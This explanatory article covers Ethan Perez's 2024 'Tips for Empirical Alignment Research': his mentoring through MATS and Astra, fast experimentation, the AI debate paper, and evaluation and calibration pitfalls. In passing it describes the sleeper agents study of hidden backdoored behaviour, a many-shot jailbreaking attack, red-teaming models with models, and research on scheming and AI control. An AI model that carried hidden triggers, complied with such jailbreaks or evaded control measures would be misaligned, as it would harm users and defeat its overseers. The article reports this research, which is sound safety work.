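# Ethan Perez's "Tips for Empirical Alignment Research" (2024)

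## Perez's research and mentoring before February 2024

*Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024) is a long post of practical advice that Ethan Perez, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had given to other researchers or used himself. He published it on 29 February 2024 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical writing on AI safety. Alignment means making AI systems behave as intended. Some researchers work on this through argument and mathematics, while empirical alignment researchers run experiments on existing models. For example, a researcher who suspects that a chatbot tells users whatever fits their politics might write a few hundred questions to expose this behavior, test several models on them, and then check whether a change in training removes it.

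The work is mostly programming. In *Aligning Language Models*, the MATS page describing his projects to applicants, Perez asked for people who would enjoy spending 95% of their time coding and running experiments, and suggested other mentors to anyone who wanted mainly conceptual or mathematical work. He wrote the post specifically for experiments on large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) and left out interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

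### Techniques and terms

Many of these experiments require a model to do something it does badly when simply asked, and the methods for getting better results vary widely in the resources they need. Suppose the task is to write test questions. With few-shot prompting, the researcher puts several good questions in the prompt and asks for another like them. With best-of-N sampling, the researcher generates N answers, perhaps 16, and keeps the one that a second model scores highest. Generating 16 answers takes 16 times as much output, but neither method requires training the model.

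Supervised fine-tuning does change the model: the researcher trains it further on examples of the desired output. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, takes more machinery. People first compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. From those comparisons the developers train a preference model, which scores which of two answers people would prefer, and then they train the main model to produce answers that score highly. (The same preference model can do the scoring in best-of-N sampling, which makes best-of-N a cheap preview of what RLHF would reward.)

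Perez uses "de-risking" to mean running the easiest test that could show an idea will fail, before putting much work into it. In *How I select alignment research projects*, an interview from early 2024, he also distinguishes top-down project selection, which starts from a problem and looks for a method, from bottom-up selection, which starts from a result that looks promising and then looks for a use for it.

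Both the DeepMind project and the debate paper below belong to scalable oversight, the search for methods of supervising AI systems on questions that the human supervisor cannot answer alone. RLHF relies on judgements roughly like a thumbs up or down, which are worth little when the supervisor doesn't understand the field well enough to assess the model's answer.

### MATS and the Astra Fellowship

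Many of Perez's junior collaborators came to him through two programmes. One, MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, earlier SERI MATS), pairs new AI safety researchers with established mentors for some months. It had 60 scholars and 15 mentors in the summer of 2023, according to *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* by Rocket, Gil and colleagues. For the following winter, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues counted 429 applicants, of whom the programme accepted 63. Scholars got an office in Berkeley, housing, a research manager and seminars, and a separate organisation offered them grants of $4,800 a month. Mentors set the entry tests for their own applicants, and many scholars applied to stay for an extension after the main programme.

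Perez influenced the selection process beyond his own group. At his suggestion, MATS hired the testing company CodeSignal to test some of that winter's applicants in general programming rather than machine learning. Rocket and colleagues report that 40% of accepted scholars got perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants. Because the test was meant to help mentors choose, the gap is not evidence that good programmers make better alignment researchers, but it does show that strong programmers were more likely to be accepted for the empirical projects.

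The Astra Fellowship is the newer programme. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, scheduled the first one for about 20 people from 8 January to 1 April 2024. It offered housing, travel and a stipend, and seated the fellows in its office among safety researchers. MATS named Perez as a mentor in its call for applications for that winter, but the later retrospective does not list him, so his newest mentees when he wrote the post may have come mostly through Astra. Henry Sleight, one of these mentees, and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, conducted the interview on choosing projects.

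Both programmes have since become better funded. Members of the next MATS cohort, from January to April 2027, will each receive $6,400 a month, plus up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* now lasts five months and pays $8,400 a month, with about $15,000 a month of computing for each empirical fellow. Constellation reports that over 80% of its first cohort are in full-time AI safety jobs, and MATS reports 75% for alumni from before 2026. Both programmes select from many able applicants, some of whom would have found such jobs anyway, so these percentages are weak evidence of what the mentoring added.

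### Perez as researcher and mentor

Perez became interested in alignment as a computer science undergraduate, after reading the careers charity 80,000 Hours and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He took a doctorate in natural language processing at New York University under Kyunghyun Cho and Douwe Kiela. He also spent time at DeepMind, Facebook AI Research, the Montreal institute Mila, Uber and Google, according to FAR.AI's profile *Ethan Perez*. While at NYU he told the Future of Life Institute that he wanted to train AI to tell people new and true things about the world. This goal already poses the problem of scalable oversight, because nobody can check new claims against known answers.

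At Anthropic he worked on the "sleeper agents" study, in which researchers tried to train hidden bad behaviour out of models. The standard safety methods they used failed in some cases. By early 2024 his team had moved on to adversarial robustness, which means making models hold up against people trying to get them to misbehave.

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez recalls being "actively bad" at implementing ideas quickly about six months into research, and he admits that after five years he had only recently begun to meet some of his own criteria. The post's more demanding passages describe targets that he thinks people can reach with practice, based in large part on his own experience.

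Perez gave feedback on each project mainly in a weekly meeting, with extra conversations as needed. Each project had two to four people working on it full time, and generally a more experienced co-adviser who was closer to the daily work. Newcomers rated their interest in several of his project ideas, and he matched each of them with one. The MATS period was two months, too short for most of this work, so MATS applicants had to put at least a 25% chance on wanting to continue with him full time, for perhaps four to six months more. Because he saw each project for an hour a week and had several running at once, he had an obvious reason to write down his general advice.

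There appears to be no published count of the people he has supervised in this way, or of their papers. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, puts the total number of researchers in its fellowships at 446, and MATS claims more than 215 publications over four years, but neither figure is broken down by mentor.

### Two projects that changed course

In the interview, Balesni asked Perez whether any moment had completely changed the direction of his work. Perez told two stories in which a language model took over a task that had been slow.

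In one project, Perez wanted sets of questions that would show whether a model says it seeks power or professes some other undesirable trait. He wrote some examples by hand and sent them to Surge, a company whose paid workers then wrote more. The workers were good at it, he says, but each round took about a week, and the task was harder to explain than he had expected. He spent about a fifth of his time on this while he concentrated on another project. One Friday he told his collaborators that he would get models to write the tests over the weekend. He began sampling on Saturday, and by the end of the weekend he had working tests, hundreds of them by his account. The other project had produced some results too, but this one was now going so much better that he dropped the other. The work became the paper "Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations".

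The second story is older and comes from Perez's internship at DeepMind with the researcher Geoffrey Irving. They wanted a collection of hard questions to which people do not know the answers, as a test bed for scalable oversight. Perez read through released sets of real Google queries but found them rather dull, mostly requests for facts. He then tried filtering very large datasets more heavily, and considered searching the text on which language models are trained. A colleague said this sounded difficult and asked whether he had tried generating the questions with a language model. Right after the meeting she sent him some she had generated, which he thought were excellent, and the project changed direction that week.

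The project then changed again. An obvious use for a model that can produce questions in bulk is to find questions that make another model misbehave, and the project became the paper "Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models". The original aim, a test bed of unanswerable questions, was no longer part of it.

Perez concedes that the idea now sounds obvious, but it was less so two or three years before the interview, when he had less faith in what the models could do. Balesni drew a slightly different lesson, that people may have to struggle with the hard version of a problem before they see the value of the easy one. Perez thought people could get there faster than he did, and said that when he sees someone doing a task by hand, his instinct now is to ask them to try it with a model first. He picked these two successes from memory, so they show how much a day or two of prototyping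 can save when it works, but not how often it fails.

### The debate paper

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), which some of his MATS scholars worked on, appeared in the same month as the post. It tested an idea that Irving and two co-authors had proposed in 2018, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less knowledgeable judge decides between them. The hope is that lies are harder to defend than truths when an opponent can attack them.

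The paper's link to Perez's group is well documented, though the group did not produce it alone. Akbir Khan of University College London led it. John Hughes ran the experiments with model judges, and Dan Valentine ran those with human judges. MATS funded both men for part of the project and lists them as fellows in its entry for the paper. Hughes and Perez confirm in *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* that Hughes was a MATS mentee in the summer of 2023. Perez was one of six advisers, and the contributions statement credits him with "a tremendous amount of experimental ideas".

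The judge had to answer questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Each story was about 7,000 tokens long (some 5,000 words), and each question had two possible answers, one of them correct. Over three rounds, each debater argued for its assigned answer in at most 150 words a turn. Debaters could quote from the story; a tool marked every quotation that matched the text exactly, and judges were told to trust only those. Khan and colleagues strengthened the debaters with best-of-N sampling (N = 16). The scorer was off-the-shelf GPT-4-Turbo, prompted to pick the argument the judge would like best, so the method required no training.

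In the first comparison, a "naive" judge saw only the question and the two answers. In the second, called "consultancy", a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could hear the model questioned before deciding. The team kept 21 of an initial 30 human judges, based on how much they agreed with one another and how good their explanations were.

| Judge | Naive | Consultancy | Debate |
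|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Without help, the model judge did about as well as guessing, which would give 50% accuracy. It reached 92.5% when it could read the whole story, so debate closed more than half of the gap between the two. Letting human judges interject during the debate did not change their accuracy, which surprised the team.

Khan and colleagues also measured how persuasive each debater was, without using the correct answers. They took the share of questions on which the judge sided with the debater, averaged over both ways of assigning the two answers, and converted these win rates into Elo ratings, as in chess. A debater rated E₁ should then beat one rated E₂ with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)), so a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss. When debaters with higher ratings argued against copies of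 themselves, judges were right more often, which is the result the paper's title refers to. In consultancy, where no one argues back, more persuasive consultants led judges astray more often.

It is unclear how far this result generalizes. The debaters' only advantage over the judge was having read the story, whereas a future system might reason better than its supervisor. Their RLHF training also inclines them to honesty. The result depended on the verified quotations, since without them a debater defending the wrong answer could have invented a plot to support it. Early in the project, the team tried debate on other datasets, where the judge and debaters had the same information, but it did not improve on the judge's unaided answers.

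Khan and colleagues won a best paper award for the work at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. Later experiments have moved to questions with no right answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) measured models' prior beliefs and found that models argue more persuasively for the side they already agree with.

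## What Perez looked for in collaborators and projects

Perez begins *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* with a list of what his strongest collaborators tend to do, and gives each item a rough weight. He says the advice suits research such as scalable oversight and adversarial robustness. His other examples include chain-of-thought faithfulness, where researchers ask whether the reasoning a model writes out is what led to its answer, and process-based oversight, where the supervisor checks the steps of a piece of work as well as the result. He also names model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour, as in the sleeper agents study.

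| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Getting ideas to work quickly: implementation speed | 45% |
| Getting ideas to work quickly: ability to get things to work | 25% |
| Driving the project: day-to-day direction | 10% |
| Driving the project: high-level direction | 10% |
| Communicating clearly | 5% |
| Other qualities | 5% |

### What the criteria look like in practice

Perez's example of excellent implementation speed is a collaborator who discusses an idea with him one day and tells him the next day whether it worked. He also wants collaborators to run so many experiments that a weekly meeting of 30 or even 60 minutes feels too short for all the results, and they have to pick out the ones that affect a decision. While a slow experiment runs, a fast collaborator runs others or writes the next one. Perez makes exceptions for experiments that take more than about 18 hours and can't be shortened,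 and for those that need a lot of programming.

Perez explains the reason for this in his remarks on hard work. Researchers usually have many reasonable ideas and can't tell in advance which will succeed, so the first one that works may be the 5th or the 20th they try. Trying 20 ideas takes four working weeks at a day each, but nearly five months at a week each, which is more than double the time his MATS scholars had in the main programme. Perez adds that people who run more experiments also get better at choosing them.

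Researchers move faster when they design small experiments and don't polish their code too early. Perez wants people to favour speed until messy code noticeably slows the project, and then clean it up. Hughes and Perez later described this as a switch between two modes. In "de-risk mode", which accounts for about 75% of Perez's work, researchers write quick notebooks (files for running code piece by piece) and mostly skip code review. A notebook of about 50 lines was enough to test many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills a long prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. If the idea works and the project grows, the team switches to "extended project mode". They add tests and code review because a bug at this stage can force them to repeat days or weeks of runs.

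Perez looked for collaborators who could get things to work, which depends on what they do after the first attempt. If the aim is to raise a metric, a strong collaborator raises it and, after some rounds of improvement, has the best method available. They find out why something failed and fix it, and between meetings they try good ideas that Perez hadn't thought of. Some collaborators succeed by predicting well which ideas will work, and others by trying a great many.

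Perez gives direction much less weight. Day-to-day direction means picking the right question and measure, and running the right version of an experiment the first time. In the best case, the collaborator brings better next steps to the weekly meeting than Perez would have suggested, and he just approves them. High-level direction means finding out which problems are worth working on. A collaborator might notice that the team is lost and write a document to clear things up, or build a working prototype of a new idea without asking first.

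Good communicators post results that readers can understand quickly and with few follow-up questions. Perez's "other" category includes doing dull work the project needs, taking feedback well, and telling him what he could do better. He also considers how much emotional energy someone adds to a team compared with how much they need from it.

### How much the weights can bear

Perez gives more weight to whatever someone is unusually good at, and he stresses execution for newcomers because he has often chosen the direction himself. MATS told applicants that his projects involved "learning to execute well on a well-scoped research project", and offered more freedom to people who had already led two or more projects. So the 70% partly reflects a division of labour between a supervisor with more ideas than time and the people who can carry them out. A researcher working alone would need a different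 balance, because they have to find the ideas too.

Perez falls short of some of these criteria himself. He thinks most people can become good or great at them in 6 to 18 months, and that deliberate practice matters more than talent for many of them. A MATS scholar who stayed for the four to six extra months he had in mind would have six to eight months in total, near the bottom of that range.

The evidence for the numbers is thin. Perez calls them rough and bases them on his memory of people who did well. He doesn't list failed projects or compare outcomes, so a reader can't tell whether people whose projects failed were slower or worked in much the same way.

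*MATS fellow selection* (2026), which analyzes several years of applications and mentor ratings, comes closest to a measured comparison. It covers the CodeSignal programming test, which MATS first tried at Perez's suggestion. The test predicted admission fairly well. When one admitted applicant was compared with one rejected applicant, the admitted one had the higher score roughly 70–78% of the time. But among those admitted, scores barely correlated with mentors' later ratings in three separate cohorts. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* concludes that whatever the test selects for doesn't carry over into research engineering during the fellowship.

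This result undermines the use of general coding skill as a stand-in for the speed Perez describes, but it doesn't refute him. Mentors rate only the people who got in, and selection had already removed many low scorers, which makes any real effect harder to see. Solving predefined programming problems also differs from turning a vague research idea into a small experiment.

According to *MATS fellow selection*, a single factor accounts for 60–70% of the variation in mentors' ratings, and all four of the rated qualities rise and fall together. Mentors seem to form one overall impression of a fellow that influences how they rate each quality. If Perez does the same, he would have trouble telling from experience that implementation speed deserves a weight of 45% and the ability to get things to work 25%. MATS also chose the weights in its own selection score by judgement, but *Are the composite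 weights right?* checks them against weights fitted to the data.

The group of MATS mentors that includes Perez still wants "someone who can run a lot of experiments quickly", according to its current page, *Anthropic*. But one reader of the 2024 post has asked whether speed should matter as much now that AI agents can write the code.

### Working norms

Most of Perez's project norms make up for how little of the work he sees. Each project has its own Slack channel, where he asks people to post after every full day of work. They say what they did last, what they will do next, and what is blocking them, including any doubts. Someone testing whether chatbots flatter their users might write that yesterday's questions worked on a small model, that they will try a larger one next, and that the wording may be giving away the expected answer.

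Perez may take a day to a week to reply to daily updates, or not reply at all. He still wants them because skimming them shows him when someone is doing unnecessary work or is more stuck than he expected. Without them, he would mostly find out at the weekly meeting, after the time had been spent. The team can cut back later if the messages become too much, and he is happy for more senior people to skip the daily updates.

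Perez prefers slides for weekly meetings, with the plots, tables and text that people want to discuss, so that nobody has to hunt for a result during the meeting. He also finds slides easier to follow than talk or a long document. He concedes that other supervisors may have different preferences.

Chua and Hughes, who both came through MATS, give more detail from the mentee's side in *Tips On Empirical Research Slides*. They first remind the mentor what the last meeting decided, since the mentor has been thinking about other projects, and then say whether the experiments worked. If they did, the mentor can look for missing controls and other reasons to distrust the result; otherwise, the discussion turns to debugging. Next, they give an agenda in order of priority, with a time for each part.

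They also put the prompt and error bars on the slides so that people in the meeting can criticise the experiment itself. For a success rate p measured on N examples, they use √(p(1 − p)/N) as a quick estimate of the standard error, and the 95% error bars extend 1.96 standard errors on either side. With a 50% success rate, the error bars are about 31 percentage points each way for 10 examples and about 5 for 400. The formula leaves out other sources of variation, such as the wording of the prompt.

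Chua spent one to two days on each set of slides at first, and later half a day, which is a lot for someone whose main job is running experiments. One commenter advised against wasting an hour of your own time to save the audience five minutes. Chua defends the time by saying that making the slides exposed problems in the experiments, such as a missing control or too few samples. If so, some of that time was spent on research.

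Perez also asks for a ranked list of next steps at each meeting. The person running the experiments knows them best, and other people find it easier to rank proposals than to come up with their own. Making the list is also good practice for junior researchers, who get feedback on their choice of experiment before spending a week on it. The most important items should come first, because groups tend to spend too long on early items and run out of time.

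Perez wants people to meet with him alone at least every four weeks, in addition to the group meeting, even if they have nothing to discuss, since some problems won't come up in front of others. Full-time members should also meet their other collaborators at least once a week. Perez says that when people don't tell him how things are going, he spends a lot of effort guessing whether they are happy or stuck, often without success. He also asks for complaints about his own supervision as early as possible.

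Parts of this routine are now common in the programme. MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream*, an earlier page for the same group of mentors, describes weekly project meetings, daily stand-ups among peers on some projects, and a primary mentor who makes the main decisions about milestones.

### Mistakes of habit and attitude

The mistake Perez mentions most often is booking too few meetings with him. He invites people to book freely and promises to tell them if they book too many, which he says has basically never happened. One of his Astra fellows agreed in a comment under *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, writing that Perez's collaborators underrated how much frequent contact with him helped. This gives Perez's view some support, though the fellow was still working with him.

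People also lose time when they post a result but leave out one or two details of how they ran the experiment, because Perez can't interpret the result without them. He asks, they answer, and another 12 hours or more may pass before he looks again. He follows many projects and forgets the specifics, so he wants the full context each time.

Junior researchers also make the mistake of worrying about being scooped, meaning that another team publishes their result first. Perez did this himself, and thinks newcomers see other people's work as closer to their own than it is. For instance, a paper on getting models to reason step by step may not help settle whether the written steps reflect the model's actual reasoning. If another team has done the same experiment, he considers it a win, because researchers can compare the two results and start the next project from there. In the interview on choosing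 projects, Perez recommends a 30-minute chat with the other team. If they are working on exactly the same problem and have made progress, he would join them or move to something else. This is sound advice for the field, but a newcomer who needs a first publication to get a job does lose something by being second.

Perez also warns against rooting for an experiment to succeed. Most attempts fail, so a researcher who counts only successes will often be disappointed. He advises asking what they learned instead, since a strange result often points to a better direction.

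Perez says that hard work helps a lot in this kind of research, but that many researchers burn out or come to dislike the work. He suggests counting productive hours, mainly those spent coding and running experiments, and adding more only gradually, over months or years, when it feels comfortable. He also says that most people he works with don't rest enough when they are ill. He urges people to get their flu and COVID vaccinations and to rest completely when they have COVID, without checking on experiments, because starting work again too early may raise the risk of long COVID.

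### Warning signs and when to switch projects

When Balesni asked in the interview what counts as an immediate red flag for a project, Perez first named the time it takes to run an experiment and see the result. If this takes more than a day, the researcher can't start a run in the evening and act on the result the next morning. If it takes more than a week, he considers it a definite warning. He is also wary of any project that needs a month of set-up before its first experiment. Some ideas are worth that much work, and he suggests RLHF, which took a capable team at OpenAI many person-months, may have been one. By default, though, he would look for a simpler experiment that gives a similar signal.

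Researchers can sometimes get results sooner by paying for more GPUs (the chips used to train and run models). In *MATS 9 retrospective and advice*, a fellow recalls leaving experiments running overnight, then realising that 32 GPUs could do the same work in 30 minutes as 2 GPUs in 8 hours, since both come to 16 GPU-hours. The fellow switched to the half-hour runs and made much faster progress. This works only when the experiment splits into parts that can run at the same time and someone is paying for the hardware.

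Perez also looks for red flags by writing a two-page plan with the problem, a possible solution and the experiments, and sending it to people whose judgement he respects. He finds that the most useful criticism at this stage is often that the project wouldn't matter much even if it succeeded completely. He says researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, are especially good at giving this kind of criticism.

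A project that fails outright is easy to drop. In Perez's experience, the more common trap is a project that makes some progress but never produces a result that clearly shows the idea working. Continuing always looks worthwhile, because another week would achieve something. He therefore compares the project with the best alternative he can think of. This also makes leaving easier emotionally, because he is moving to something more exciting. The comparison led him to drop his main project and work on the model-written tests instead. But he gives no example of a project he left too early or kept too long, and no rule for how many weeks of slow progress are too many.

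Balesni pointed out that Perez could see the better option only because he had two projects running at once. Perez replied that he mostly wouldn't recommend this to junior researchers, because a first-time researcher has to attend the meetings, read the papers and keep track of the code before contributing anything. By his rough estimate, this takes up nearly all of a 20-hour week, so net output is close to zero, while a 30-hour week leaves about 10 hours for progress. Beyond 60 hours, he thinks the gains are larger still, because the researcher has the whole codebase in mind, can build on earlier experiments and gets more ideas from colleagues.

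On these figures, two projects at 30 hours each leave 20 useful hours a week in total, while one project at 60 leaves at least 40. The figures are illustrative rather than measured, and they leave out fatigue, which Perez warns about. A 60-hour week is also well above the 40 hours that the MATS programme expects. MATS allows 20 hours only in exceptional cases, and by Perez's estimate a first-time researcher on that schedule would get almost nothing done. That seems too pessimistic for someone whose project has few meetings and little code to learn.

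Perez suggests that beginners who want to know their alternatives ask other people which directions look promising and write a two-page plan for one of them. If it still looks good, they can pause their main project for a week to de-risk the new idea, then decide which of the two to continue.

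## How to test an idea quickly, and the technical mistakes to avoid

Most of Perez's technical advice follows from the principle of reducing uncertainty as fast as possible, which he takes from Jacob Steinhardt's essay "Research as a Stochastic Decision Process". Steinhardt wrote the essay in 2018, as a graduate student at Stanford. He says he had made little progress for over a year before working this way, and afterwards completed a project every four months on average, though he had also changed other habits. MAIA, an AI alignment group at MIT, still recommends the essay to students on its course.

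### Which step to do first

Suppose a project has two steps that must both succeed. Step A takes 10 days and works 90% of the time. Step B takes 2 days and works half the time. Starting with B is faster on average, even though A is more likely to work, because the researcher can skip A whenever B fails. Starting with B takes an average of 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 days, while starting with A takes 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8 days. The project has a 45% chance of success in either order.

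Steinhardt's rule is to do the steps in order of how informative they are per unit of time, and he measures this in two ways. One is the expected time saved, as in the example above. If a step succeeds with probability p and takes time T, and the researcher only finds out at the end whether it worked, the best order runs from the highest value of (1 − p)/T to the lowest. (Steinhardt thought this method impractical for long projects, because K steps can go in K! different orders. But comparing two neighbouring steps at a time gives the same ranking for any number of independent steps.)

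His other measure assumes that a step can fail at any moment, at a constant rate λ. The chance p of completing the step is then e^(−λT), so λ = ln(1/p)/T, the formula given in Commoncog's *A Better Way To Allocate Your Career Time*. Step A has a rate of about 0.01 failures a day and step B about 0.35, so B again goes first.

The two measures sometimes rank tasks differently. Steinhardt compares a 30-minute task that works 90% of the time with a 4-hour task that works 40% of the time. The short task ranks higher on expected time saved, but the long one has a slightly higher failure rate, at 0.23 an hour against 0.21. He admits that such numbers are made up in practice, so a difference this small isn't a reason to choose either task. The rule is most useful when the difference is large, as between A and B.

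It is often better to find a quick way to learn whether B is possible than to finish B first. For example, before spending days preparing a large dataset, Steinhardt would download a few thousand examples and look at some by hand. Perez thinks this kind of check is especially quick with language models, because one message to a chatbot may be enough. He estimates that careful researchers can gain at least ten times as much information per unit of time this way, though he has not measured it.

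Miranda (2026) teaches a similar rule in a Stanford research course: find the biggest uncertainty in the project and reduce it first. Miranda treats speed as a separate skill, whereas Steinhardt combines uncertainty and time in one number.

### The order of attempts

Perez gives a fixed order of methods for trying to get a model to do something, and says to skip a step only for a very strong reason. Unlike in Steinhardt's situation, any one of the methods may be enough on its own, so the best one to try first is the one with the highest chance of success per unit of time, p/T. Suppose an hour of chatting with a model has a 20% chance of solving the problem, and 24 hours of work on fine-tuning has a 60% chance. Chatting first takes 1 + 0.8 × 24 = 20.2 hours on average, and fine-tuning first takes 24 + 0.4 × 1 = 24.4 hours, so it is better to start with chatting, which is less likely to work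 but much quicker to try.

As an invented example, suppose a team wants to know whether chatbots correct their users' mistakes. The team needs hundreds of questions that contain a false assumption, such as "In which year did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize?" (he won only one), and wants a model to write them.

The team starts by sending 10 to 100 messages to various models in an ordinary chat window. The first questions may be too silly to fool anyone. The team then rewrites the prompt to explain what the questions are for, describe a good one and warn against the mistakes the model keeps making. This takes an afternoon and needs no code. If the questions still aren't good enough, someone writes 1 to 10 excellent examples by hand and adds them to the prompt, because showing what makes a false assumption plausible is often easier than describing it.

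The third step is few-shot prompting on a larger scale. The team finds an existing set of labelled questions and puts as many as it can into the prompt, perhaps until the prompt is full. This step comes after the first two because someone has to find and check the data, and long prompts cost more to run, but the team still doesn't have to train anything.

Best-of-N sampling comes fourth, and Perez considers 8 samples acceptable and 100 great. If 5% of the model's questions are good and the scorer always recognises them, this method produces a good question 34% of the time with 8 samples and 99% of the time with 100. Temperature controls how random the choice of each word is, and top-p excludes the least likely words. Perez starts with both at 1, which leaves the model's natural variety untouched. If quality is too low, he reduces temperature to about 0.8 and top-p to about 0.95.

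The fifth step is supervised fine-tuning. By now the team may have good questions from the earlier steps to train on. Fine-tuning takes more work because the result depends on settings such as the learning rate (how far each update changes the model), the batch size (how many examples go into each update) and the number of epochs (passes through the data). Perez suggests starting with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose default settings he found pretty good.

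RLHF is the last resort because it takes more time and computing power and requires more complicated code. Before trying it, the team should look closely at what best-of-N sampling selects. If the highest-scoring questions are just long and convoluted, the scoring is flawed, and reinforcement learning would train the model to write more of them. Best-of-N may also make RLHF unnecessary. Perez notes that it often scores as well or better, citing OpenAI's WebGPT, a model that answered questions by searching the web.

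Perez recalls that before building a method for training models on written feedback, he spent a day or two checking whether a model could use such feedback when it was in the prompt. It could, which gave him a reason to develop the training method.

A failure early in the list is weak evidence against an idea. Steinhardt warns that one failed version of an approach rules out only a tiny fraction of the possible versions. Perez partly deals with this by retrying the same idea with stronger methods, but he doesn't say how far down the list to go before giving up. The list also fits some projects poorly. Anyone studying what training does to a model eventually has to train one, as the sleeper agents team did, so prompting can only help with the preparation. In the interview, Perez also says rapid experimenting is less useful in more conceptual areas such as AI control (keeping AI systems safe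 even if they try to misbehave), where researchers first need to be clear about what they want to demonstrate.

### Overnight runs and smaller tests

After the first tests, most of a project consists of running experiments, and Perez wants one running almost all the time. He limits experiments that will be repeated often to about 16 hours. A run that starts at 5 p.m. finishes by 9 a.m., so the researcher can spend the day studying the result and preparing the next experiment, then start it that evening. This allows about five runs in a working week. A 26-hour run would end at 7 p.m. the next day, after most people have gone home, so the researcher would not read the result until the following morning and would complete about half as many runs.

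Researchers can shorten a run by switching to a smaller model or by using quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely so that it runs faster. When fine-tuning, they can use LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, or make fewer passes through the data with a higher learning rate. Shorter prompts and answers also save time. Perez recommends checking that the model stops where it should, since it may be generating unneeded text.

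Some of these shortcuts change the experiment. A small model might be unable to write subtle false assumptions, and the team in the example could wrongly conclude that larger models can't either. Shortening the answers is safer if the team needs only one question from each sample.

Perez also suggests cutting large test sets to 1,000 examples, or even 300. He says 300 was the minimum for clean trends in some experiments for the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. At 50% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 5.7 percentage points with 300 examples and 3.1 with 1,000, by the error-bar formula Chua and Hughes use for their slides.

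Comparing two methods on separate sets of examples multiplies the margin of error by √2, to about 8 points with 300 examples each and 4.4 with 1,000. A team with 300 examples per method can detect a jump from 50% to 65% but can't reliably detect an improvement to 55%. Testing both methods on the same examples usually helps, because differences in difficulty then affect both equally.

Hu (2026) found similar numbers in *Safety-Flag*, a benchmark that uses seven existing collections of examples to test how well language models identify harmful content. The ranking of the models was already stable with about 100 examples from each collection, or about 700 in all. But these models differed widely in quality, and ranking close competitors would take more examples.

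### Losses and preference scores

Perez warns about several results that are easy to misread, the simplest being a test loss no better than chance. The loss on one example is −ln(q), where q is the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, and the test loss is the average over examples the model hasn't trained on. A model that assigns equal probability to every class has a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 with two classes and ln 4 ≈ 1.386 with four. If a fine-tuned classifier's loss stays above this baseline, its probabilities are worse than uniform guessing, and something may be wrong with the data or the settings.

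Perez also recommends looking at both loss and accuracy, because one can improve while the other gets worse. Suppose a model answers ten two-choice questions, assigning 60% probability to the correct answer on seven and 40% on the other three. Its accuracy is 70% and its loss is 0.63. After more training, it assigns 99% to the correct answer on eight questions and 1% on two. Accuracy has risen to 80%, but those two questions raise the loss to 0.93, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by assigning 50% to every answer. The second model is better for a researcher who needs only the labels, but worse for one who needs the probabilities.

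Preference models train on comparisons, so only the differences between scores for the same prompt are meaningful. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt would leave those comparisons unchanged. A score of 4 therefore means little by itself, and a researcher can't compare it with a score of 6 on another prompt.

Perez's remedy is to score a reference answer to the same prompt, such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", and apply a softmax to the two scores. If the answer scores s and the reference scores r, the probability that people would prefer the answer is

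e^s / (e^s + e^r) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − r))).

If an answer scores 4 and its reference scores 2.5, the gap is 1.5 and the probability is 82%. If an answer to another prompt scores 6 but its reference scores 7, the probability is only 27%, so the answer with the higher raw score does worse against its reference.

A mediocre question would be a better reference than a refusal. Almost any attempt at writing a question about Einstein would beat a refusal, so every probability would be close to 100% and the team would learn very little from them. In best-of-N sampling, the team can use the raw scores because all the candidates answer the same prompt.

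### Probabilities from models trained with RLHF

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Perez says that preference models (when compared against a reference) and language models before RLHF are well calibrated, but that language models after RLHF are not. When classifying text with an RLHF model, he would use its top choice and ignore its average probabilities.

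The training objectives explain why. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, consider a model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could reduce its loss by lowering its confidence on those questions, and ordinary pretraining should find such an easy improvement. Reinforcement learning instead maximises expected reward, so the best strategy is to give all the probability to the answer with the highest reward, even if its reward is only slightly higher. Perez therefore regards any probability left on other answers as a sign that training is unfinished.

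He makes an exception for training with a KL penalty, which grows as the model's probabilities move away from their original values. If π₀(y) is the original probability of answer y, r(y) its reward and β the strength of the penalty, the fully trained model gives y a probability proportional to π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β). Suppose two answers were equally likely at first and their rewards differ by 1. The answer with the higher reward ends up with a probability of 73% if β = 1, and more than 99.99% if β = 0.1. So the penalty can keep a fully trained model from becoming deterministic, but the probabilities still depend on the chosen β and don't estimate how likely an answer is to be true.

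Later experiments mostly support Perez. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning systematically broke this calibration, as did having the model reason step by step. RLHF may not be the only cause, since *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work that also links the damage to supervised fine-tuning.

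His claim about ordinary language models also needs qualifying. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that even the base models tested were badly overconfident on mathematical problems, with a typical gap of more than 30 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers made the overconfidence worse. The finding on step-by-step reasoning may explain part of the gap, since models usually work through mathematics step by step.

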